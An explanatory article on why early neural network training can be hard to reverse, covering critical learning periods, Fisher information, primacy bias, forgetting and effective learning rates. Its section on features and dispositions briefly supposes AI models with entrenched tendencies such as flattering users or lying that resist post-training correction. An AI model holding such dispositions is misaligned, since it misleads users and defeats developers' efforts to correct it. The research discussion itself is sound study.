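# Why early neural network training becomes hard to reverse: the proposed mechanisms

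## What does it mean for early training to be hard to reverse?

In research on artificial neural networks, entrenchment means that something a network learned early in training persists despite later training that should change it. In the best-known example, from image recognition, a network that sees only blurred photographs early in training can end up worse at classifying sharp ones, even after long training on sharp photographs. Neuroscientists have known since the 1960s that something similar happens in animals. If a kitten grows up with one eye covered, its vision in that eye stays poor after the cover comes off. Biologists call this sensitive stage of early life a critical period, and computer scientists have borrowed the term. A critical learning period is an early stretch of training in which a temporary fault in the data, called a deficit (here, the blur), causes a lasting drop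 in the network's performance.

The question matters in practice because developers train large AI models in stages and rely on later stages to correct earlier ones. Such correction sometimes fails, and several competing explanations differ on what should become hard to change and when.

### Networks and how they learn

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It is made of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple curve called an activation function. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the layer below as its inputs. A deep network has many layers. In an image network, the lowest layers typically respond to edges and textures, higher layers combine these into shapes and objects, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible answer.

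Training usually starts from random weights. The network processes a small batch of examples, and a formula turns the mismatch between its outputs and the right answers into one number, the loss. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew a little. Gradient descent then moves all the weights a small step the other way:

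w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, ∇L(w) for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Each step is called an update, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. A popular variant, Adam, rescales each weight's step using a running record of that weight's recent gradients.

Developers rarely keep the learning rate fixed. A typical schedule raises it over the first updates (warmup) and lowers it later (decay, or cooldown), so that the network changes quickly at first and then settles. This complicates the study of entrenchment, since tiny late steps alone could preserve early learning. For this reason, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) left out the cooldown in *Lost but not erased*, where they trained speech recognisers on one language and then another. They did so even though one extra epoch with cooldown would have cut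 the error rate on German words from 6.17 to 5.34 percent.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in two broad phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous and varied collection of documents. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, while reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

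### The blur experiment

Achille, Rovere and Soatto ran the founding experiment on critical learning periods in neural networks, reported in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017; published version 2019). They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. For the first t epochs they blurred every image by shrinking it to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging it again, which destroys fine detail but keeps the broad layout of colour and shape. They then trained on the sharp images for another 160 epochs, regardless of t, so every network got as much clean training as the control network, which never saw a blurred image.

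The network recovered if the blur ended early enough, but when the blur lasted past roughly the first 40 to 60 epochs, final performance dropped severely, with up to three times the error of the control. The damage grew smoothly with the length of the blur, and the sensitive period coincided with the phase in which a network trained without blur improves fastest.

To separate the effect of timing from that of duration, Achille and colleagues ran a second test in which they blurred the images for only 40 epochs and varied when the blur began. Sensitivity to the blur peaked near epoch 30, in the middle of the rapid-learning phase, and blur that began much later did little or no harm. The first-layer weights gave some idea of what had gone wrong. A normally trained network develops many filters in that layer that pick out fine detail, while a network switched to sharp images too late kept the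 smooth, coarse filters it had formed on blurred ones.

The paper tied the sensitive window to a rise and fall in Fisher information, which measures how much a network's output probabilities change when its weights change slightly. It also claimed that no amount of additional training would overcome the damage. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the main experiment with another architecture and got the same drop, at accuracies about one percentage point lower overall. But Pawlak also closed most of the gap by resetting the learning rate to its initial value once the blur ended. "Permanent" in the original paper is therefore best read as permanent under the training schedules it used.

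### Facts that an explanation has to fit

Achille and colleagues varied the deficit, the network and the training method, and the results rule out several easy stories.

Some early deficits did no lasting harm. Networks that began with upside-down photographs recovered fully once the images were turned upright. So did networks that began with permuted labels, where, say, every cat was labeled "ship". These networks had trained on faulty data for as many epochs as the networks trained on blurred images, so training time alone doesn't explain the lasting harm from blur. Upside-down photographs still contain edges and textures at every scale, and permuted labels can in principle be corrected in the last layer alone. Blur, however, removes the detail a network needs to learn its fine-detail filters.

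Missing material can't fully explain the harm either. Networks given pure random noise in place of images during the deficit ended up worse than the control but clearly better than those given blurred images, even though blurred images contain a good deal of information about photographs and noise contains none. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network wrongly learns from blurred images that the world has no fine structure, whereas it learns nothing about photographs from noise. If so, the harm comes at least partly from what the network did learn.

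Pawlak tested a wider range of image faults. At moderate severity, changes in brightness or colour saturation left no measurable gap, fog and motion blur left gaps of less than two percentage points, and pixelation, compression artefacts and added noise left gaps of more than two. Brightness is about as low-level a property as an image has, so the original contrast between harmful low-level faults and harmless high-level ones needs narrowing. Damage to spatial detail seems to matter most. Noise does not fit this explanation neatly, because among three faults that Pawlak compared across severities, noise added to the image did the most harm at moderate strength but the least at extreme strength, where it obscures nearly everything else.

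Blur also did more damage in networks with more layers. Achille and colleagues discounted the obvious explanation, vanishing gradients, in which the training signal fades on its way down to the lowest layers. Gradients in the lower layers of the impaired networks had not shrunk, and a ResNet, whose shortcut connections carry gradients downwards, showed an even sharper critical period.

Changing the training method altered the shape of the effect but did not remove it. The effect appeared with Adam as well as with ordinary gradient descent. It also appeared with a constant learning rate, though over a longer timescale, so a decaying schedule cannot be the only cause. However, the constant rate was only 0.001, one fiftieth of the usual schedule's starting rate of 0.05.

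### Four things "irreversible" can mean

Researchers do not always mean the same thing when they say that early learning is hard to undo. They make four different claims, and one can be true of a network even if the others are false.

The blur experiment supports the claim that a network trained first on blurred images has worse final performance than one with a clean start, even after ample corrective training. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, class critical learning periods as a form of primacy bias, in which a network does worse on later data because of what it was trained on first. The early data need not be faulty. Pawlak trained networks on only 1,000 clean images before giving them the full set, and they finished further behind than the networks that started on blurred images.

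Not every change of data leaves such a gap. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained language models on one human language and then switched them to a second. These models learned the second language at least as well as models trained on both from the beginning. A lasting difference can also be a benefit, and it may not show up in how well a model predicts text, which is the usual measure. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) gave small language models a brief warm-up on an artificial memory task, about one percent of the pretraining data, followed by billions of tokens (word pieces) of ordinary text. The models predicted text about as well as models without the warm-up, but after fine-tuning they scored up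 to 3.9 points higher, on a 100-point scale, on questions that require several dependent steps. The same artificial data had no such benefit when it came after pretraining.

A weaker claim is that the network reaches the desired level but needs more training to get there. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) gives a clean example, in which small networks first learned addition in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Different learning rules led to different internal solutions, one concentrated and one distributed. All the networks then switched to subtraction under the same rule. Those with the concentrated solution took 580 epochs on average to reach 90 percent accuracy, and those with the distributed one took 1,496. In practice, slow learning and lasting damage are easy to confuse, because if training ends too early, a slow network looks just like a permanently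 worse one.

Early training can also leave a *hidden trace*, which survives inside the network even though performance recovers completely. Plantinga and colleagues modelled their speech recognisers on children adopted abroad, who lose their birth language. After a switch from German to French, the networks' German fell within 4,000 updates to about the level of guessing from context without hearing the audio. Their French reached 93.6 percent accuracy, compared with 93.7 percent for networks trained only on French. Yet the lowest four of the twelve layers that process the sound still organised German speech somewhat as a German-trained network does. When training returned to German, these networks reached a set level in 14 percent fewer steps than the French-only networks. They also beat networks that had started with English, so the advantage came from German in particular.

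*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) found a less specific trace. Pairs of networks began with identical weights, learned two groups of handwritten digits in opposite orders, and then trained on an identical stream of all ten digits. In five pairs followed for 50,000 shared updates, average accuracy differed by only 0.18 percentage points, but the internal representations remained measurably different and the two networks disagreed on about 3 percent of test images. This is good evidence that networks with different training histories can remain different after further training on the same data, but weaker evidence that they retained anything specific from the early task, because two training runs that diverge for any reason may settle into different and equally good solutions.

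Finally, some researchers mean a general *loss of plasticity*, a decline in a network's ability to learn new data of any kind. Lyle and colleagues mainly use the term for networks that become less able to reduce even their training loss. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) defines plasticity as the ability both to fit new data and to generalise from it, and reports that this loss of plasticity depends heavily on how abruptly the tasks change. A network that has lost plasticity would struggle with sharp photographs, new languages and any other new data, whereas entrenchment concerns one particular thing that persists. The blur experiment alone cannot fully distinguish the two, because it tests the impaired network only on sharp versions of the same photographs.

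All four differ from catastrophic forgetting, which *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) defines as the loss of performance on old tasks as a network learns new ones. Forgetting is the opposite of entrenchment, because later training changes the network too much rather than too little. Protecting old knowledge tends to get in the way of new learning, a problem specialists call the stability–plasticity dilemma. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, measure the two failures separately. For forgetting, they save a copy of the network after each stage of training and check how much better the pooled copies do than the single network that kept training. For loss of plasticity, they compare a network trained repeatedly on a growing data set with one trained from scratch on all the data at once.

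A network can forget a skill while some of what it learned early stays entrenched. The German-to-French recognisers forgot how to recognise German but kept part of what they had learned from it in their lowest layers. Rapid forgetting of a skill is therefore poor evidence that the network has lost the lower-level learning behind it.

### Features and dispositions

Most of the experiments so far concern perceptual features, which are internal representations of a property of the input, such as an edge or a speech sound. Much of the worry about AI systems concerns behavioural dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act in a certain way across situations, such as honesty or a habit of flattering the user. There are several reasons to doubt that results about perceptual features also apply to dispositions.

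One difficulty is measurement. Researchers can count misclassified photographs, but according to *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), they can only infer a disposition from behaviour across many prompts and contexts. Asking the model to describe itself is no substitute for observing that behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned items from psychological questionnaires into about 2,300 everyday dilemmas and gave them to 25 language models. The models' descriptions of themselves predicted their advice poorly. Many said they think before acting, then recommended the impulsive option.

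Researchers also disagree about how much stable behaviour there is to measure. *EigenBench* (2025) scored five models on their values under five different instructions about what character to adopt. The instruction accounted for 79 percent of the variation and the underlying model for 21 percent. The paper takes the model's share as a sign of real dispositions that persist across prompts. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) is more sceptical. A tendency that disappears when the prompt changes is not stable enough to be entrenched, so a test of entrenched behaviour must first show that the behaviour is stable across prompts.

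How hard something is to reverse may also depend on where it sits in the network and when in training it was learned. Many later computations use an edge detector, so altering it disturbs them all. Much less might depend on a disposition. In the blur paper, the closest thing to a behavioural deficit came from permuted labels, which taught the network wrong responses but left its perception intact, and this had no lasting effect. That is only weak evidence that bad dispositions are easy to correct, because corrective training contradicted the wrong labels on every image, whereas nobody can retrain honesty in every situation where a model might lie. Developers also shape dispositions largely in post-training, when the network already has its features, while the blur was applied to a network with random weights. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites contrary evidence from 2025, in which behaviours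 from pretraining proved harder to remove by post-training than the reverse.

Behaviour and features can also change at very different speeds within one network. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules to generate text, but they could still interpret those rules in text they were given. That ability began to decay only after orders of magnitude more training.

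The time to suppress the behaviour was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, as one would expect if a steady gradient pushed the weights in one direction. The time to lose the representation was proportional to 1/η², which fits a slow drift caused by random noise accumulating over many updates.

A model pretrained on English and French gave a similar result. Well before the hundredth update of fine-tuning on English alone, it had almost stopped writing French. If French text returned to the training data at that point, the model recovered the language immediately. It relearned French much less readily once its internal representations of the language had begun to decay. Those representations were still nearly intact at update 100, so a test of the model's output alone would have wrongly counted French as gone.

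## Does the rise and fall of Fisher information close the window?

Achille and colleagues, who ran the blur experiment, also proposed the first explanation of critical learning periods. They found that blur does the most harm around the time Fisher information peaks. They argued that a network forms its important connections while Fisher information is high and loses the ability to rearrange them as Fisher information falls. Most of the later evidence suggests that this fall doesn't stop a network from changing, despite the striking match in timing.

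### What Fisher information measures

Suppose a network with weights w gives the probability p_w(y|x) to answer y on input x. A small change δ in the weights shifts these probabilities a little. The usual measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart:

KL = E_y[ log p_w(y|x) − log p_(w+δ)(y|x) ]

E_y stands for an average over answers drawn from the network's own probabilities. To see how the shift depends on δ, expand the second logarithm in powers of δ. The constant part cancels. The part proportional to δ contains the average of ∇ log p, which is always zero, because the probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are:

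E_y[∇ log p] = Σ p · (∇p / p) = ∇ Σ p = ∇1 = 0

That leaves the part that grows with the square of δ. It contains −E_y[∇² log p], and differentiating the sum of the probabilities twice shows that this equals the average of ∇ log p multiplied by its own transpose. Averaging over the inputs as well gives

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = E_x E_y[ ∇ log p_w(y|x) ∇ log p_w(y|x)ᵀ ]

F is the Fisher information matrix, with one row and one column for each weight. (Achille and colleagues leave out the ½, which affects only the scale.) Each diagonal entry measures how much a small change to that weight changes the predictions. If the entry is close to zero, changing the weight, or even deleting it, has little effect.

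A network with a million weights has a matrix with a trillion entries, so researchers usually report only the trace, the sum of the diagonal:

tr F = E_x E_y[ ‖∇ log p_w(y|x)‖² ]

To estimate the trace of the Fisher information, one gives the network an input, draws an answer at random from the network's predicted probabilities, computes the gradient as if that answer were correct, and squares the gradient's length. The estimate is the average of this squared length over many such draws. Because the calculation doesn't use the true label, the trace doesn't measure the size of the gradient that training produces.

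The word "information" can also be confusing, because Fisher information is used in two ways. Achille and colleagues treat the trace as the amount of information the weights hold about the training data. Physicists apply the same formula to data instead of weights, to find how precisely they can estimate an unknown quantity from a measurement. *Fisher Information Flow in Artificial Neural Networks* (Weimar, Rachbauer and colleagues, 2025) tracks this second kind from layer to layer, so its results are not directly relevant to how easily weights change.

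### Two phases, and what blur does to them

Achille and colleagues found that the information in a network, as measured by the trace of the Fisher information matrix, rose steeply while accuracy was improving fast, then fell once accuracy began to level off, even though accuracy was still rising slowly. They call the first phase memorisation and the second reorganisation or forgetting, and they compare the second to the pruning of synapses in a growing brain. The log-determinant of the matrix followed the same course.

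They then compared the trace with the network's sensitivity to short spells of blur at different epochs. After a simple exponential fit, the two curves lay close together. This is surprising because the trace describes a healthy network at one moment in training, whereas each point on the sensitivity curve comes from a different network, damaged at that moment and tested only at the end. The size and variability of the ordinary gradient showed no clear trend, with or without blur, and did not follow sensitivity.

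Achille and colleagues found the distribution of Fisher information across layers more informative than the total. Without blur, the largest share was in the middle layers, which handle details of intermediate size. Under blur it moved to the top layers, because blur had destroyed the small and medium-sized structure that the middle layers would have processed. When the blur ended early, the top layers' share quickly fell and the middle layers' share rose. When it lasted until epoch 100, each layer's share stayed almost constant for the rest of training. Upside-down images, which cause no lasting harm, did not change the distribution. Achille and colleagues call the ability to move Fisher information between layers "information plasticity", and they identify the end of the critical period with its loss.

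One of their own results counts against the simplest version of this account. Blur raised the total trace, which stayed well above that of a healthy network even after the images became sharp. They suggest that the trace rose because the network had to memorise the labels of individual images it could no longer classify properly. But if a low trace made a network hard to change, the blurred network should have been easier to change than the healthy one. The explanation must therefore depend on how Fisher information is distributed across the layers, or on something that happens when it peaks.

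The share of Fisher information in each layer also poorly predicts where the effects of early training persist. The networks trained on blurred images kept their coarse filters in the first layer, far below the layers where Fisher information had concentrated. Plantinga and colleagues likewise found the trace of German in their speech recognisers mainly in the lowest layers. When they replaced these layers with ones from a network that had never learned German, the advantage in relearning German disappeared.

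### The bottleneck

Achille and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why the peak should matter. In a loss landscape, each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. Fisher information approximates the landscape's curvature, so a high trace suggests steep walls nearby and a low trace suggests flatter ground. On their reading, a network passes through narrow passages as it learns useful features, then comes out into a wide valley, and early training determines which valley it reaches. If the data change after the network has left the last narrow passage, it stays trapped in a valley that suited the old data.

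They prefer this picture of a series of passages to a simpler one, in which blur pushes the network towards a single bad solution, because accuracy declines smoothly as the period of blur gets longer. If there were a single bad solution, a network would either fall into it or escape it, so accuracy should drop abruptly at some length of blur.

The valley explanation has gaps, however. Fisher information describes the loss only near the network's current weights, so it doesn't show how high the valley's walls rise farther away. Switching from blurred to sharp images also changes the loss itself, so what was a valley before the switch may not be one afterward. Pawlak also succeeded by resetting the learning rate, which suggests that larger steps could largely overcome whatever held those networks back.

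Achille and colleagues found that networks harmed more by the deficit finished training in sharper minima, meaning low points in the loss with steeper sides. They caution that this sharpness may be an "epiphenomenon", a by-product of the damage rather than its cause, because early training had already largely determined how well a network would perform.

### A confident network can still change

A network with two weights can show why a falling trace need not mean a loss of adaptability. The network multiplies its single input, fixed at 1, by one weight and then by the other to produce the logit. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), turns the logit into p, the probability of answering "yes". If both weights equal w, the logit is w².

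The gradient of log p_w(y) with respect to either weight is (y − p)w, where y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The average of (y − p)² over the network's own answers is p(1 − p). Adding up the two weights gives

tr F = 2w²p(1 − p)

Now suppose the correct answer is "yes", so training makes w grow. The last column of the table gives 2w²p², the squared length of the gradient if someone flips the label to "no" at that point.

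| w | p | Fisher trace | Squared gradient after a label flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.502 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.39 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.14 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.002 | 18 |

The trace rises and falls much as it does in a real network, for two unrelated reasons. It first rises because each weight has more influence on the output as the weights grow. It then falls as the network's predictions become confident, because a small change in the weights hardly alters a probability already close to one.

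The trace is tiny and about the same size at w = 3 and w = 0.1, but flipping the label produces a squared gradient of about 18 at w = 3 and one more than 3,000 times smaller at w = 0.1. We therefore can't tell from the trace alone whether a network has barely begun to learn or has learned its answer thoroughly, even though a contradictory label produces a far larger gradient in the second case.

The weights hardly move without the contradiction, though. If the label at w = 3 stays "yes", the squared gradient is about 0.0000003. So confidence keeps a network's weights from changing much only when new data agree with what it has learned. This fits the blur paper, where permuted labels were harmless.

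A strong gradient doesn't guarantee full recovery either. In this toy network, flipping the label drives both weights down together towards zero, where p is one half and the gradient vanishes. To learn to answer "no", the network needs one weight to change sign, which can happen only if the two weights differ at least slightly. This obstacle lies near zero, far from the confident state in which the trace first collapsed.

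Confidence has the same effect in full-sized networks. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) examines elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method that uses Fisher information to prevent forgetting. EWC estimates each weight's Fisher information after one task, then penalises changes to the weights with high values during the next. Liu and Chang show that the estimate for a weight in the final layer contains the squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer. When the network is right and confident, this factor is close to zero, so EWC rates the weights that produce its best answers as unimportant and does little to protect them. To correct this, they reverse the sign of the logits while estimating importance, so that confident, correct predictions are treated as badly wrong and the estimates rise. The corrected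 method preserved old knowledge substantially better.

EWC treats weights with low Fisher information as free to change, which is the opposite of the idea that low Fisher information closes a window. EWC's failure in confident networks suggests that "free to change" is the more accurate description of these weights.

Critical periods also don't depend on a fall in Fisher information caused by confidence. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found them in networks that minimise squared error and output plain numbers rather than probabilities, so the networks have no confidence to gain. If we assume a fixed amount of noise around the output, the corresponding Fisher trace for the two-weight network is proportional to 2w², which grows with the weights and never falls as the fit improves.

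### Lowering the trace on purpose

Correlation can mislead in either direction, so experiments that deliberately change Fisher information are more useful. *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2021) started from the familiar observation that image networks trained with a small learning rate often fit their training data perfectly but do worse on new images than networks trained with a larger one. With a small learning rate, the trace of the Fisher information rose sharply during the first few epochs. Across different learning rates on three standard image datasets, a higher early trace went with lower final accuracy.

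They then added a penalty to the loss:

new loss = usual loss + α ‖average gradient for labels drawn from the network's own predictions‖²

The number α sets the strength of the penalty. Because the labels come from the network, the penalty lowers the Fisher trace and doesn't use the correct answers.

Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the penalty at learning rates deliberately set 10 to 30 times smaller than the best one. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised a simple network's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.7 percent, above the 76.9 percent the network reached at the best rate without it. On TinyImageNet, a larger dataset, the penalty raised a different network's accuracy from 52.6 to 56.7 percent, above the 54.7 percent reached at the best rate without it. The penalty also improved accuracy in four of five settings that already used the best learning rate.

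When Jastrzębski and colleagues switched the penalty on only later in training, it no longer closed the gap, although a short delay at the start sometimes helped. *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) similarly reports that weight decay and random alteration of the training images, two other common ways to reduce overfitting, have their effect early and matter little near the end.

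Part of the benefit seems to come from slower memorisation. Jastrzębski and colleagues replaced a quarter of the labels in the CIFAR-100 image dataset with random ones. The Fisher penalty raised one network's accuracy from 41.7 to 60.2 percent because it slowed the learning of wrong labels more than that of right ones. But penalising gradients computed with completely random labels worked about as well in most of the tests. Early in training, a network's own predictions are close to random, so the two penalties are nearly the same. It is therefore hard to say whether the benefit comes from limiting Fisher information in particular or simply from keeping early gradients small.

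Another experiment by Jastrzębski and colleagues comes closer to showing entrenchment. They trained one network for 20 epochs with settings that kept the trace of the Fisher information low, and another with settings that let it rise. They then continued training eight copies of each network, all with the settings that let the trace rise. The copies with the high early trace always ended in sharper minima, so a difference from the first 20 epochs persisted through later training under the same settings. However, each set of eight copies came from a single network, and the training data never changed.

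The study gives good evidence that the early phase affects final accuracy and that a penalty on curvature can improve it. It does not show that a lower trace makes early learning easier to undo, because none of its networks first learned something that later data contradicted. Neither this paper nor the blur paper includes the experiment that would connect them, which would train a network on blurred images, control the trace during or after the blur, and test whether the network recovers. If the fall in Fisher information closes the window, a network whose trace is kept high should still be able to recover.

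A high early trace can also accompany better accuracy. In *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Liu and Gurevych (2024) first trained only a network's top layers, then unfroze the lower ones block by block. In networks that started from random weights, this raised both the trace and sharpness early in training. When they used the trace to time the unfreezing, accuracy on corrupted handwritten digits rose from 33 to 54 percent, and accuracy on two sets of colour photographs rose by about one percentage point. They divide the trace by the number of weights being trained, so some of the increase in the trace may reflect which layers were counted.

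They found that early Fisher information did not predict how well a network would perform on unfamiliar data, but that the moment when it stopped changing rapidly was a good time to unfreeze more layers. For the image networks, this timing beat randomly chosen timings in 83 percent of comparisons. It also worked for a language model that learned a task in English and then had to perform it in other languages. Fisher information can evidently mark the end of a sensitive phase without causing it to end.

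### The same measure in agents that learn by acting

Reinforcement learning is a harder test because an agent gathers its early experience while it still acts badly, and it often trains on that stored experience many times. In *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting* (Falzari and Sabatelli, 2025), simulated robots learned to move using a standard algorithm with an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. On some tasks, the Fisher trace rose sharply and then declined while the robot was still improving. Falzari and Sabatelli interpret this pattern as characteristic of primacy bias.

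Falzari and Sabatelli tried to reduce the influence of early experience by adding random noise to the weights after every tenth update, with more noise where Fisher information was low. The gains were large on the two most demanding tasks. A four-legged robot scored 873 points on average, compared with 583 without the treatment, and a humanoid scored 137 compared with 69. The full results are mixed, although Falzari and Sabatelli describe their method as consistently better. The untreated agent scored higher on five of the ten tasks, including swinging up a two-part pendulum, where it scored 145 points compared with 6 for the treated agent.

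Random noise that ignored Fisher information also produced much of the improvement. Using Fisher information to guide the noise made learning steadier and added a modest further improvement on the hard tasks. These results support the view that disturbing the weights can make early learning easier to reverse, but only slightly support the idea that Fisher information helps identify where to disturb them. The treatment also lowered the trace of the critic's Fisher information, which Falzari and Sabatelli count as evidence of reduced primacy bias. That argument is circular because they had defined the bias by the shape of the trace.

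*Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025), another reinforcement learning study, found a lower and steadier trace in agents with many weights removed. The paper interprets this as a possible sign of flatter minima and a greater capacity to keep learning, whereas Achille and colleagues associate a falling trace with the loss of that capacity. Both interpretations rest on correlations, and the two-weight network shows that a low trace can arise in quite different states.

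### Language models

A critical period does not seem to follow automatically from successful learning, because Constantinescu and colleagues found none in language models. In their main experiment, the models switched to English after six passes through the data on a first language. To rule out the possibility that six passes were too few, they repeated the experiment with 48 passes on each language. They again found no critical period, and the models still lost much of their first language after the switch.

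They could create a critical period artificially with EWC. After training on the first language, they added this penalty to the loss:

λ Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of training on the first language, Fᵢ is its Fisher information, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the models kept more of the first language and learned the second one worse. More training did not help, because the penalty limited how well the models could perform, not just how fast they learned. Ordinary training has no such penalty. Fisher information held the weights in place here because Constantinescu and colleagues added a term that used it to do so, and that term held the weights with high Fisher information most firmly.

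A small follow-up adds little so far. Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, trained a two-layer model on English for 70 updates and then on German or Finnish. EWC reduced the movement of the weights, scaled by their Fisher information, by about 6 percent and barely changed the internal representations in the model's main layers. They ran each condition only once and did not record the penalty's size during training, so the penalty may have been too weak.

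However, language models can lose plasticity after their training data changes enough times. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes models that learned eight languages in a repeating cycle. The researchers tested how quickly the models could then learn Vietnamese, and looked for the point in the cycle after which this learning began to get worse. If a window had closed permanently during the first phase of training, learning should have worsened at the first switch of language. It worsened later, which looks more like a gradual loss of plasticity than a single early one.

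*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) proposes a different cause for such wear. A language model contains attention heads, small components that determine which earlier words to draw on. Each head's attention starts out diffuse and becomes more specialised during training. On this account, a model struggles to form a new skill when it has no unspecialised heads left. During a long period of training on other data, the heads' attention became 45 percent more sharply peaked, and this increase closely tracked the growing harm to later learning. When the researchers reset only the attention weights in five models that could no longer learn the skill, all five learned it. Nobody has yet shown as directly that changing Fisher information alone restores a network's ability to learn.

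Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update. In the blur experiment, Achille and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made the critical period longer and less sharp, while networks without it had a shorter, more abrupt one. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports that stronger weight decay during pretraining led to larger gains from fine-tuning, sometimes even when the pretrained model had started out worse. Weight decay acts directly on the size of the weights and affects Fisher information only through them, so an explanation based on weight size fits both results at least as well as one based on Fisher information.

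## Do larger weights and smaller effective steps explain it?

A network's weights usually grow during training, and in most modern networks a given training step changes large weights proportionally less than small ones. A network may therefore seem unable to unlearn something only because its effective steps have become too small. Experiments that enlarge the steps again suggest that smaller effective steps account for much, but not all, of the lasting damage seen in image networks.

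### Why the size of the weights matters

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers. Such a layer takes the sums that a group of units has computed, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. If all the weights feeding into it double, the sums double and so does their standard deviation, which leaves the output unchanged. This property is called scale invariance. For any positive number α, the loss satisfies

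L(αw) = L(w)

Only the direction of the weights matters to the output, but their size still affects learning. Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives α∇L(αw) = ∇L(w), so

∇L(αw) = ∇L(w) / α

Weights twice as large have a gradient half as large. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, worked out the consequence for a training step. Write w as its length ‖w‖ (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) times a direction u of length 1. An ordinary step w − η∇L(w) then equals ‖w‖u − (η/‖w‖)∇L(u). Dividing by ‖w‖ leaves the change in direction:

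u ← u − (η/‖w‖²) ∇L(u)

The network learns as if its weights had length 1 and its learning rate were η/‖w‖², which is called the effective learning rate. One factor of ‖w‖ arises because larger weights have smaller gradients, and the other because a sideways step of the same size turns a longer weight vector through a smaller angle. Adam largely removes the first factor because it divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so its effective rate is η/‖w‖. If the weights triple in length, the effective rate falls ninefold under gradient descent and threefold under Adam, even though the developer's setting, η, stays the same.

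Scale invariance also makes the weights grow. Stretching w does not change the loss, so the gradient has no component along w, and each step of gradient descent is at right angles to the weights. By Pythagoras,

‖w_new‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖∇L(w)‖²

The right-hand side is at least ‖w‖². As *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) points out, the weights therefore grow without limit at a fixed learning rate, and each step has less relative effect than the one before. If the gradient at length 1 keeps roughly the same size, the effective rate eventually falls as one over the square root of the number of updates, so it is a tenth as large after a hundred times as many updates.

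Weight decay of strength λ counteracts this growth by shrinking the weights by a fraction ηλ at each update. Growth and shrinkage eventually balance, and the effective rate settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ), so stronger weight decay leads to larger effective steps. These formulas are exact only for weights that feed directly into a normalisation layer. In a network without such layers, larger weights can make gradients grow instead.

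### A head start that does harm

The best-known practical example predates this explanation. When new data arrive, a developer can save time by warm-starting, which means continuing to train the existing network instead of starting again from random weights. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on half of a dataset until they stopped improving, then on all of it. These networks fitted their training data as well as networks trained from scratch but did worse on new images.

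On CIFAR-10, a ResNet trained with Adam reached 74.4 percent accuracy after a warm start and 78.0 percent from random weights. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it reached 35.0 and 41.4 percent. The gap almost disappeared on an easier dataset of house-number photographs. Even a few epochs on the half-sized dataset lowered accuracy somewhat. Logistic regression, whose loss is convex, never lost more than one percentage point from warm starting.

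These networks trained at a constant learning rate of 0.001. Ash and Adams also tried rates of 0.01 and 0.1 with various batch sizes. Some warm-started networks then caught up with fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights bore little resemblance to their starting weights. The larger steps seem to have removed the harm by erasing most of what these networks had learned in the first round.

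Ash and Adams found a gentler remedy, which they called shrink and perturb. Before each new round of training, they changed every weight as follows:

w ← λw + small random noise

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. When images arrived in batches of 1,000, a λ of 0.6 matched the accuracy of training from scratch and took much less time. The paper's explanation is that a warm-started network already gets the old images right, so new images produce much larger gradients than old ones. Shrinking the weights evens out the gradients because it makes the network less confident without changing its answers much.

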